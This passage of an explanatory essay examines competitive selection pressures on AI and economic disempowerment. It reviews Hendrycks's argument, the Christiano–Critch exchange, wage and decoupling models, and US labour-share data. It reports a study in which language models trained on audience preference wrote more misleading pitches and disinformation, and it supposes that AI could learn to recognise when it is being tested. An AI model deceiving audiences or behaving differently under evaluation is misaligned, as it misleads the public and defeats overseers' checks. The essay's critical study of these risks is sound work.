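His other premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. He uses chess programs as an example. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing millions of games, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. The example shows that developers will give up some transparency for better performance, but not that the resulting programs will be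 selfish, since a program can be hard to understand and still do what its owner wants.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that helps a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job can count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also includes AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Even a perfectly obedient system can be selfish in this sense. So if both premises are true, the most successful systems still won't necessarily turn against their owners, and the danger depends on which selfish traits spread.

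In the most extreme version of the argument, some AI systems can edit their own values. As in Alexander's multipolar trap, systems that still cared about beauty or friendship would lose out to others, until those left cared only about spreading. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence".

Selection can also serve people well. Hendrycks describes how Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Users could easily see when a page failed to load, so they switched to the browser that suited them better. But customers can't always tell whether a product is good, so an AI system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

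### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether language models become less honest when they learn from what an audience prefers. It used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. El and Zou told the models to be truthful and had them write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

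For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

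This setup is a small-scale version of selection. The two messages differ, the audience prefers one, and training makes the model more likely to write that way again.

After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a larger model acting as judge, found a problem in their messages.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
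|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales pitches** | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Disinformation in campaign statements** | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Populist language in campaign statements** | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Disinformation in social media posts** | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| **Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts** | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

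Nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in a thousand to 13. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off is less neat than the abstract suggests. Nobody bought anything in the study, so the "gain in sales" is how far the share of contests won exceeded 50%.

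It's also unclear how much the dishonesty helped the models win. Qwen's trained sales pitches won barely more than half of their contests, even though more of them were misleading than before training. Llama's posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. A more direct test would check whether the same model's dishonest messages won more often than its honest ones, which would measure δ, the advantage that dishonesty gives.

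The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by biography. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation again rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

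Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is close to its result with the simulated audience, so the training made its pitches more appealing. But the participants only read descriptions. Customers can return a disappointing product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish false claims.

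The largest increase came from a single round of training, which raised Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts from 1.7% to 4.8%. Under the selection rule, a 5% annual advantage would take about 22 years to produce the same change. However, the increase was much smaller with the second audience, and nobody knows whether the rate would keep rising over further rounds.

El and Zou expect that AI assistants may increasingly do people's shopping. If a buyer's assistant chose products by how appealing their descriptions were, sellers would have reason to train their models to write whatever persuades it. But an assistant could also check every claim against the manufacturer's specifications, which few shoppers have time to do, and selection could then favour honesty.

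### Designers, monopolies and regulators

One objection is that people design AI systems, whereas lions evolved without a designer. Developers can test a system for deception before they release it, and can repair every copy at once if they find a fault. Hendrycks replies that competition shapes developers' choices. A company that selects its AI for success in the market is doing what natural selection would do. If it refuses to build a selfish but profitable system, another company may build one.

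That reply is strongest for traits that help sales and are hard to detect. To add repair to the selection rule, suppose that developers find and fix a fraction m of the systems with a harmful trait each year. A rare trait then spreads only if δ is greater than m, and its share settles at 1 − m/δ. If developers fix 10% a year, a trait with a 5% advantage dies out, but one with a 50% advantage ends up in 80% of systems. A concealed trait can spread with a much smaller advantage. If concealment lowered the repair rate from 10% to 2%, the trait with the 5% advantage would reach 60% of systems instead of dying out.

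Selection also weakens when one company dominates, because there is less variation for it to act on. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to compete. Its trustworthy researchers then determine what nearly all advanced AI is like. He considers this highly improbable, and it would make everyone dependent on the laboratory's good intentions.

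Today's market lies between these extremes. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of two models, so they varied far less than a biological population does. But customers can give copies of one model different instructions, as in the case of the two companies and the law, so a market with few models can still contain many kinds of agent.

A dominant supplier can also block a harmful use for all its customers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media, and they could still train the open models for all three uses. A supplier's rule therefore prevents a use only to the extent that customers can't switch to another model.

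Regulation could remove the advantage of a harmful trait for all competitors. Suppose a deceptive sales system earns a company an extra $1 million, and regulators catch one offender in ten. The fine must be more than $10 million to make deception unprofitable on average. Regulators also have to measure the right thing. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but let them pollute more on the road. The rules rewarded cars that passed the test. A capable AI system might likewise learn to recognise when someone is testing it.

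Hendrycks says that anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different kinds, and that they won't compete much. A sceptic doesn't need to argue all of this, because under the rule above, a harmful trait dies out even in a large, varied and competitive market if people fix it faster than it spreads.

### How quickly people would lose ground

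Selection could favour owners who care only about growth, but act too slowly to matter much. Paul Christiano argued this in an exchange with Critch about the Production Web, a story in which automated companies stop serving people. Critch had said that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other values, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano replied that holding human values puts an organisation at too small a disadvantage to make much difference.

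His example concerns saving. Suppose an owner's wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that the owner saves and invests. Let s be this owner's saving rate and s̄ the average rate. When the whole economy grows G-fold, the owner's share of it changes by this factor:

G^(s/s̄ − 1)

The table assumes that the average owner saves 99% and that the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Owner's saving rate | Part of the original share that remains | Owner's wealth compared with the start |
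|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 69% | About 6,900 times as much |
| **90%** | 43% | About 4,300 times as much |
| **50%** | 1% | About 105 times as much |

Christiano estimated that an owner who saved 95% would lose about half of their share. Under these assumptions, they would lose only 31% of it, and the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the share halved. The calculation therefore supports his argument more strongly than his own estimate does, at least for owners who spend only a little more than average.

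An owner who always spends half of their income loses nearly all of their share of total wealth. But someone who becomes thousands of times richer doesn't need to keep spending half. If the owner kept spending the same absolute amount as at the start, that amount would soon be a tiny fraction of their income, and they would keep about 55% of their original share. Most of the loss would come early, while the owner was still fairly poor.

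Faster growth wouldn't change these results, but it would bring them sooner. An economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 310 years to become 10,000 times larger, while one that doubles every year needs about 13.

The calculation applies only to people who own investments and can keep them, not to those who live on wages alone. Christiano saw more danger in war and insecure property rights than in differences in saving. He also pointed out that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than low savers would lose through this slow drift. Low-tax countries might gain ground on the rest, but he expected that shift to be even slower.

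Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but disagreed about the early part of the transition, when automated businesses are still spreading. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a group begins to put efficiency first. The change is too subtle, and each advantage it brings too small, to make the leaders of A and B negotiate a rule against it. But the advantages add up to a large one. The group gradually comes to dominate A, which becomes more productive and begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to stop the group, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up.

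The selection rule shows how this could work. Suppose a company can drop any of 20 safeguards, and dropping each one adds 2 percentage points to its annual growth. If companies with 1% of the market dropped a single safeguard, they would need about 230 years to reach half the market. A regulator who looked only at that safeguard would see little reason to hurry. If the same companies dropped all 20 and the advantages added up to 40 percentage points, they would need only about 11 years.

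Christiano counts what owners spend on the things they value, while Critch is more concerned with what they lose by limiting how their companies operate, for example by making an automated company wait for human approval. Those losses could be much larger than the spending. If human review halved a company's growth rate while its rivals did without it, the company would keep only 1% of its original share as the economy grew 10,000-fold. That is the same result as for the owner who saves 50%, but getting richer wouldn't help the company unless it also found a faster way to review decisions.

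## How an economy could stop serving human wants

Christiano's cautious owners lose part of their share of the economy but still become thousands of times richer. That wealth helps them only if it still buys food, housing and whatever else they want, and some researchers think it might not. They worry about decoupling, in which human wants have less influence on what an economy produces. In a fully decoupled economy, mines, power stations and factories could keep expanding while mostly supplying each other.

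Decoupling is different from unemployment. Everyone could have a job building data centres that benefit no one, or everyone could be out of work and still decide what companies make by spending their dividends. It is also different from inequality, since a billionaire's yacht satisfies a human want, even if only one person has it. Decoupling is also separate from the flaws of gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output. GDP has always been a rough guide to how well people live, because it leaves out unpaid care and counts the rebuilding of a flooded house. Better statistics might help people notice decoupling sooner, but would not undo it.

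Investment makes decoupling hard to recognise. A new power station adds to GDP in the same way whether it will light homes or run machines that build more power stations. Most investment so far has served people eventually, so an investment boom is a sign of decoupling only if it never produces the things people want.

### From a cup of coffee to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses coffee to explain why economies serve people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas all do their part, mostly for their own gain. Customers have money to spend mainly because they also do paid work. This can work without anyone caring about the customers, but only while somebody needs their labour.

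People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and refusals to work for companies they dislike. AI could weaken these methods too. A harmful company that struggles to recruit people could use AI workers instead, and a union has less power if software can do its members' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without planning to, through ordinary buying and working, matters more than these deliberate methods. They think people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

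The argument from there to disempowerment has five premises:

1. Economies serve people because people supply labour that companies need and have money that companies want.
2. AI replaces most of this labour, so most people can no longer earn a living from wages.
3. A growing part of output goes to investment and to companies run by AI.
4. Nothing else restores people's claims on output or their part in economic decisions.
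5. Machine and human uses compete for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford to outbid the machines.

The first four premises lead to relative disempowerment, in which people keep or gain wealth but lose their share of economic influence. Absolute disempowerment, in which people lose the means to meet even basic needs, normally requires the competition for resources as well.

The second premise goes against two centuries of experience, in which machines took over some tasks and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes the same point about the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical tasks and people moved to work that needed more thought. If machines can also do the thinking, people may have no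 more advanced work to move to.

Companies could bring this about without anyone wanting it. Competition pushes them to adopt AI, as in Critch's Production Web. AI labour is also easy to expand, because a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers that run it, while a new engineer needs years of training. The law adds another incentive, since minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to people and mostly not to software. If these raise the cost of a person's day of work from $100 to $120, an employer would choose an AI system that does the same work for $110, even though the person would be cheaper without the added costs.

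The last incentive in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from expectations alone. A student who thinks software will soon take over translation has less reason to study languages, and an agency has less reason to train translators. Both may put their time and money into AI instead, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. But if too few people train before the software is good enough, the remaining translators can charge more, which attracts new ones. So the prediction is self-fulfilling only if AI improves faster than the shortage draws people back.

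The fourth premise is a large assumption, because people without wages could still live on investments, public benefits or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well this way for a long time. But income is only half of the premise. If software chooses both what a household buys and where its savings go, the household could be rich and still have little effect on what companies produce.

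### How people could gain for decades and then lose

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of disempowerment differ. Suppose a machine-run sector, whose output goes only to other machines, makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 20% a year. The other 99% serves people and grows by 2% a year, as do people's incomes. The machine-run sector overtakes the rest of the economy after about 28 years. By then people's incomes have risen by about 74%, so their loss is only relative.

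Households also have to compete for resources. At the start, a household spends 30% of its income on food, housing and energy, all of which depend on a fixed supply of land and other resources. If buyers in both sectors spend a constant share of their money on these resources, the price of the resources rises in line with total output. The last column of the table shows the share of its income the household would need to buy the same food, housing and energy as at the start.

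| Year | Machine-run sector's share of output | People's income (start = 100) | Part of income needed for the original necessities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 100 | 30% |
| **10** | 5% | 122 | 31% |
| **20** | 21% | 149 | 37% |
| **28** | 49% | 174 | 58% |
| **34** | 72% | 196 | 105% |

For the first ten years, a household would hardly notice the machine-run sector. By year 34 its income would have nearly doubled, but even all of it would no longer buy the necessities the household started with. Ordinary statistics would look good for most of this time, with total growth rising from about 2% a year to about 11% in year 28.

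The example leaves out several things that would help people. Technology can get more out of a fixed supply, as when better crops let the same field feed more people, and machines could use deserts or other places where few people want to live. Households that own land would also receive the higher rents. The first people to become worse off in absolute terms would therefore be those who own little and spend most of their income on necessities.

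Besides being priced out, people could lose access to what they need if companies stopped maintaining supply chains that only people use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this might happen as people's share of spending shrinks. Access could become very uneven, with goods that consist mostly of computation almost free and those that need land and materials too expensive for ordinary budgets. Someone might have endless entertainment but be unable to afford a flat.

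### What happens to wages

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson modeled how wages could rise for a long time and then fall steeply. In his model, machines raise the value of human work as long as people and machines do different jobs, because each job done well makes the others more valuable. Once machines can do nearly every job, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost, so wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

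He calculates the economy's growth rate, g, as follows:

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the rate of general technical progress, which he sets at 1% a year, n is the growth rate of the human population, which he sets at 1.5%, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. He assumes their price halves every two years, so d is about 35%. The other letters represent how much each input contributes to production: α for human labour, β for ordinary capital such as factories, and γ for computers.

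Before machines can replace people, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once they can, computers take over labour's contribution, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months.

Hanson's results are Malthusian for the machines, whose numbers grow so fast that income per worker collapses, while how people fare depends on whether they own capital. With wages halving every two years, a person who earned $50,000 a year from work and owned nothing would earn about $1,560 ten years after the change. A person who started with an income of only $5,000, all from investments, and kept the same fraction of the world's capital would by then receive about $450,000.

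The change could also be quick. In another version of the model, machines take over one type of job after another, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. In one case Hanson gives, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. This case assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the last of those jobs as in the first, that computer prices again halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year.

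Many people do not own enough capital to live on. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, model this by assuming that only capitalists and skilled workers save. They find that automation increases both growth and inequality under a wide range of assumptions about how it affects jobs.

Wages need not collapse if there is something only people can provide. Some customers may value being served by a real person, if only for status. If such services kept a fifth of labour's former importance, Hanson's economy would take 27 months to double instead of 18, but wages would rise as it grew. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* likewise finds that pay can be high even when labour's share of income is very low. If that share fell from 60% to 1% while output per person grew a hundredfold, the average wage would still rise by two thirds. Workers would then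 be better off than before but have almost no weight in the economy, so they would be disempowered in relative but not absolute terms.

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), an article from the economics newsletter Economic Forces, gives a standard reason to expect that people will always have some useful work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at programming and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person does in one hour, AI gives up as much programming as a person does in ten hours. A person providing the same care gives up only one hour of programming. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, meaning they give up less to provide it, and the economy produces more if they do it.

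This is correct as long as AI systems have other valuable work to do, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If an hour of AI time costs $5 and provides as much care as ten hours of human work, a customer who looks only at price will pay a person no more than 50 cents an hour. According to the article, wages may fall in some tasks, and the lower wage keeps people competitive. Wages adjust the same way in Hanson's model, and he notes that they could fall below what a person needs to survive.

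### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that companies need customers. If people lose their wages, they can't buy what the machines make, so companies would stop making it long before people became irrelevant.

National accounts suggest otherwise. Leaving aside government and foreign trade,

output = consumption + investment

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for someone. When a company replaces a worker, the money it saves goes to its owners, to its suppliers or, through lower prices, to its customers. If the owners spend their gains on new data centres, that money becomes income for the companies that build them. Total spending can therefore stay high even though less of it goes on things that people consume.

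The Economic Forces article *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* used these accounts to reassure people about a fictional scenario from the firm Citrini Research. The scenario, published in February 2026, describes an economic crisis in 2028 in which AI produces "Ghost GDP" that never circulates through the economy. The article replies that no such output can exist. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, as in the scenario, the other ten points would go to the owners of capital, who would consume some of the money and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment. This is a good argument against the idea that output could soar while all spending collapses. But it also removes an obstacle to decoupling, because it means that investment can replace consumers' spending.

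In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander illustrates how far that could go with an imagined company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. An automated investment fund buys it, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change could be profitable, but together they remove every human purpose from the business.

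In the simplest case, two companies could sustain each other. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses the robots to mine ore and make steel. Suppose each robot lasts a year and in that time produces enough steel for 1.2 new robots. The number of robots then grows by 20% a year without any human customers, for as long as ore and energy last.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to companies that sold to people, so every chain of customers should lead back to somebody's wants. He thinks a rich person could pay to set one up but sees no reason anyone would.

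He does describe two ways around this. One is gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine's output could end up far from anything people want. For example, if each layer preserves 99% of the connection, 37% is left after a hundred layers, and if each preserves 95%, less than 1% is left. But errors don't have to add up, because a truck company will stop buying batteries that don't suit its trucks, so every sale corrects some of the drift. The connection is most likely to fail where buyers can't judge what they are paying for, or where the buyer is software with a poorly chosen goal.

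The other way is deliberate. A philanthropist might set up an automated foundation that pursues mathematical research forever. Alexander thought a foundation with 0.1% of the money would direct only about 0.1% of the economy, but its share could grow. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to saving, as in Christiano's calculation, but the average owner saves only 25% and grows richer by 2% a year. A foundation that reinvested everything would grow by 8% a year and own half of all wealth after about 120 years. Wealth shifts to the owners who save most much faster here than in Christiano's example, where the average owner already saved 99%.

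One reader of the essay objected that even if AI made most people economically useless, a few million very rich people would remain, because somebody must have owned the first AI systems. These owners' wants would still guide production. The result would be extreme inequality rather than decoupling, at least while they kept control of what they owned.

### Could companies automate away their own customers?

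In the accounts, somebody always receives the income from whatever companies sell, but people may not spend enough to buy everything companies could make. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing companies could automate so much that they damage their own market, even if they all foresee the damage.

In the paper's illustrative example, a company saves $70 by replacing a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $30. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so is $70 worse off. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

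Each further task is harder to automate than the one before. The share of its work that a company chooses to automate is

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of companies, and k is how quickly the difficulty rises. (The α here has nothing to do with the one in Hanson's formula.) A group of companies that wanted the highest total profit would use ℓ in place of ℓ/N. The table applies the formula to the numbers above, with k set at $100 for illustration.

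| Number of companies | Share of work automated | Gain in each company's profit, as a share of its original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 35% | 6.1% |
| **2** | 53% | 4.6% |
| **10** | 67% | 1.2% |
| **Very many** | 70% | None |

With very many companies, competition doubles automation and eliminates the whole gain in profit, while workers lose twice as much as they would under a single company. If AI were only slightly cheaper than people, the companies could end up worse off than before. If AI cost $80 per task, for example, each company would save $20 by replacing a worker, but the industry would lose $35, so automation creates the same prisoner's dilemma as rushing.

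So the loss of customers does not necessarily make companies hold back. A single dominant company would bear the whole loss and hold back, but a company with many rivals bears only a small share. Better AI makes the problem worse in this model, because each company also hopes to produce more and take sales from the others. They can't all succeed, so those gains cancel out.

The basic model has an obvious gap because it assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that owners' purchases shrink the problem but remove it only if they are large enough. With the numbers above, owners would have to spend half of their profits on the industry's products. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), which models a similar feedback within a region, also finds that owners' spending usually changes the size of the feedback without removing it. The feedback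 can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other jobs in the same area, but not if they move away and spend their wages elsewhere.

Owners may consume very little of what they gain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that when expected AI profits raise the value of people's investments by a dollar, consumption rises by only about 1.6 cents. People rarely spend much of a rise in share prices, which makes the low figure less surprising. The figure also leaves out investment. *The AI Layoff Trap* leaves it out too, and covers only one industry over one period, so money that leaves the industry in that model could be paying for power stations elsewhere.

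Investment largely determines whether the economy would slump or decouple. If companies want to invest everything that owners save, total spending holds up and production shifts from consumer goods to machines. That avoids a slump but could lead to decoupling. If owners want to save more than companies want to invest, interest rates normally fall until borrowing rises enough to close the gap. When rates can't fall any further, sales drop and the economy slumps, with companies producing less than they could. Governments know a good deal about fighting slumps, which are painful and hard to miss, but they would have much less warning of decoupling during a boom.

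The article from Economic Forces also points out that cheaper production lowers prices and leaves customers with money for other things. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure incomes and profits in dollars, and they acknowledge that this understates how much people could buy if AI made goods cheaper. A worker whose income fell by 30% would still be better off if prices halved. But prices fall most for things that machines can make more of, so land and energy may not get much cheaper.

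They also describe what would count as evidence for their theory. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so mass layoffs together with falling profits would be hard to explain in other ways. They expected to see this first in industries with many competitors and very capable AI, such as customer support. They said that as of March 2026, layoffs had not reached the scale or speed the test requires.

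### New work and the limits to growth

Most economists who study automation would first question the second premise, because new technology has usually created tasks as well as removing them. Cash machines did work that bank tellers used to do, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent more of their time on sales and service.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, changes as AI spreads. The share falls and then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. Even 40% is far above the near-zero share that the argument for disempowerment depends on. However, the simulation assumes that people will do the new tasks. Bank tellers moved into sales because cash machines couldn't sell mortgages. If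 AI could learn a new task as soon as it appeared, the task would add to output without adding much to wages.

Growth could also be far slower than Hanson's 45% a year. His result depends heavily on how fast computers become cheaper, and the table shows the growth his formula gives for other rates of price decline.

| Price of computers | Growth while people do most jobs | Growth when machines do them |
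|---|---|---|
| **Halves every 2 years** | 4.3% | 45% |
| **Halves every 10 years** | 3.2% | 12% |
| **Stops falling** | 2.9% | 4.3% |

In Hanson's model, if computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy run by machines would grow no faster than the original economy with people in it. Hanson considered his assumptions conservative in other ways. He mostly kept the rate of technical progress fixed, for example, although a larger economy might learn faster.

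Other economists also allow for AI speeding up invention. Carvalho describes a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which income per person becomes infinite within a finite time if AI takes over the production of ideas. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the result is better read as meaning that growth would accelerate until something the model leaves out, such as energy, limited it.

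Carvalho also describes the opposite extreme, in which GDP shrinks sharply. People who see that they can't compete with AI might stop learning difficult skills, so their abilities would decline just as the machines improved. Meanwhile, a small elite could get everything it wanted from its own machines and stop trading with everyone else. He presents this as an unlikely worst case, but it is useful because it shows that people could lose their place in the economy even without growth.

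Industrial countries have long had fairly stable growth in output per person and a fairly stable labour share. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that AI might break either pattern or both. Decoupling could therefore happen even with slow growth. If the machine-run sector in the earlier example grew by 7% a year instead of 20%, it would still become the larger sector, but only after about 96 years. People would have much longer to notice and respond, and their incomes would be nearly seven times as high by then.

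Shortages of land, energy and materials would slow the machine-run sector but also raise the price of necessities. The slowdown would protect people only if it came while they could still afford what they needed. In the example with fixed resources, if shortages cut the sector's growth to 2% in year 20, the original necessities would go on taking 37% of a household's income. If this happened in year 34, they would go on taking 105%.

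## What present data show about decoupling

In the earlier example of decoupling, the machine-run sector was still only 5% of the economy after ten years. Ordinary fluctuations in economic statistics could hide such a sector if it existed today. No single figure measures how far human wants determine what an economy produces, so researchers must rely on indirect signs.

| Measure | What it would look like if decoupling had begun | What else could cause the same thing |
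|---|---|---|
| **Labour share** | A long fall with no floor | Weaker unions, production moving abroad, rising prices |
| **Household consumption as a share of output** | A long fall with no recovery | War, or an ordinary investment boom |
| **AI investment as a share of output and of growth** | A rise that never leads to more goods for people | Early spending on products that people will buy later |
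| **Purchases and business decisions that AI makes without review** | A rise that people can't easily reverse | People handing over chores they are glad to lose |
| **Trade between AI agents** | A rise in sales with no person at the end of the chain | Agents shopping on people's behalf |

The United States has long-running official data series for the first two measures. Analysts have to estimate AI investment from broader categories, such as computers and software, and the national accounts do not report the last two measures.

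### A long fall in the labour share

Official figures show a long decline in labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe labour's share of American output as "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century.

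The two figures cover different things. The official series leaves out government, non-profit organisations, farms and the value of living in a home one owns, so it covers about 76% of the economy. It also estimates what self-employed people earn for their work by assuming the same hourly pay as employees. The level of 60% could therefore still be right for the whole economy, but the claim that labour's share has been stable is harder to defend. At today's proportions, labour's share in the remaining 24% would have had to rise by about 42 percentage points to cancel the fall since 1960.

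Most of the decline in the labour share came before modern AI. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, cites an official figure of 63.9% for early 2000, so the share fell by about 2 points in the previous four decades and by about 11 points afterwards. At least 6 of those 11 points were lost by the time the share settled into its 2010s range. McGeever (2026), in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, attributes the decline to weaker bargaining power, new technology and globalisation. He also cites an estimate that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33%. If that whole gap had gone to the owners of capital, the labour share would have fallen by 30%, but even the drop from 66.2% to 53.0% is only a 20% fall. The rest of the gap probably reflects which workers and prices the estimate uses.

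AI might still explain the latest lows. A simple identity helps to test this:

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

The labor share grows at roughly the growth rate of hourly pay, minus that of output per hour, minus that of prices. In the second quarter of 2026 the share fell from 53.7% to 52.9%, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) linked the fall to a productivity boom. But prices were rising much faster than output per hour. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports annual growth of 2.7% in hourly pay, 1.4% in output per hour and 7.0% in prices. Together these rates imply that the share would shrink by 5.7% a year, or about 1.4% in three months, which accounts for the whole fall.

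Pay was growing faster than productivity, and labor's share fell because prices grew much faster than either. Higher energy prices, caused by the fighting with Iran, may be part of the reason, since they raise oil companies' income without raising most people's pay. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should account for more of the fall.

Small movements in the share also deserve little weight because the figures are revised after publication. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a preliminary 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which was later revised to 53.7%. The second-quarter figure was revised from 52.9% to 52.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised its data back to 2021 and still called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record, although it looks like a small recovery from 52.8%.

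The argument for disempowerment depends on labour's share of income falling close to zero. At the average rate of decline since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year, that would take roughly 130 years. The share could fall much faster if AI becomes able to do most jobs, but the present trend doesn't show this.

### Work, productivity and profits

Total working hours haven't fallen either. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2% and output by 2.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. Even this improvement may have little to do with AI, since Hiring Lab sees it as a recovery from a productivity slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022.

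These totals could hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose young people in the jobs most exposed to AI work 1% of all hours. If a fifth of them lost their jobs, total hours would fall by only 0.2%, and ordinary hiring elsewhere could cancel that out. A better test would compare young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same companies over time, since a struggling company should cut both kinds of job. Researchers would also have to check whether the exposed jobs grew unusually fast in the 2022 hiring surge, because a later fall might then only be a return to normal.

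Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas proposed mass layoffs together with falling profits as a more specific sign of trouble. Neither is visible in economy-wide data. Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) describes layoffs as historically low and reports that profits rose in both the second and third quarters. But their theory concerns particular industries, and a crowded industry such as customer support could be in trouble while the economy as a whole looks healthy. McGeever noted in February that Amazon and other large firms were dismissing tens of thousands of workers, but thought it unclear how much of this was due to AI.

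Rising profits and a falling labour share are consistent with relative disempowerment, because workers are getting a smaller part of a growing total. The same pattern occurred in many earlier periods when companies gained bargaining power. Hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, so the average worker was not becoming poorer in absolute terms.

### What households buy

Decoupling concerns what an economy produces, so consumption is a more direct measure than wages. Kulveit and colleagues call American consumer spending "fairly stable" at around 70% of GDP. That is about right for recent years, but the share has changed a great deal over a longer period, as the table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows.

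| Year | Household consumption as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| **1929** | 74.0% |
| **1932** | 81.8% |
| **1940** | 69.3% |
| **1941** | 62.7% |
| **1942** | Under 54% |

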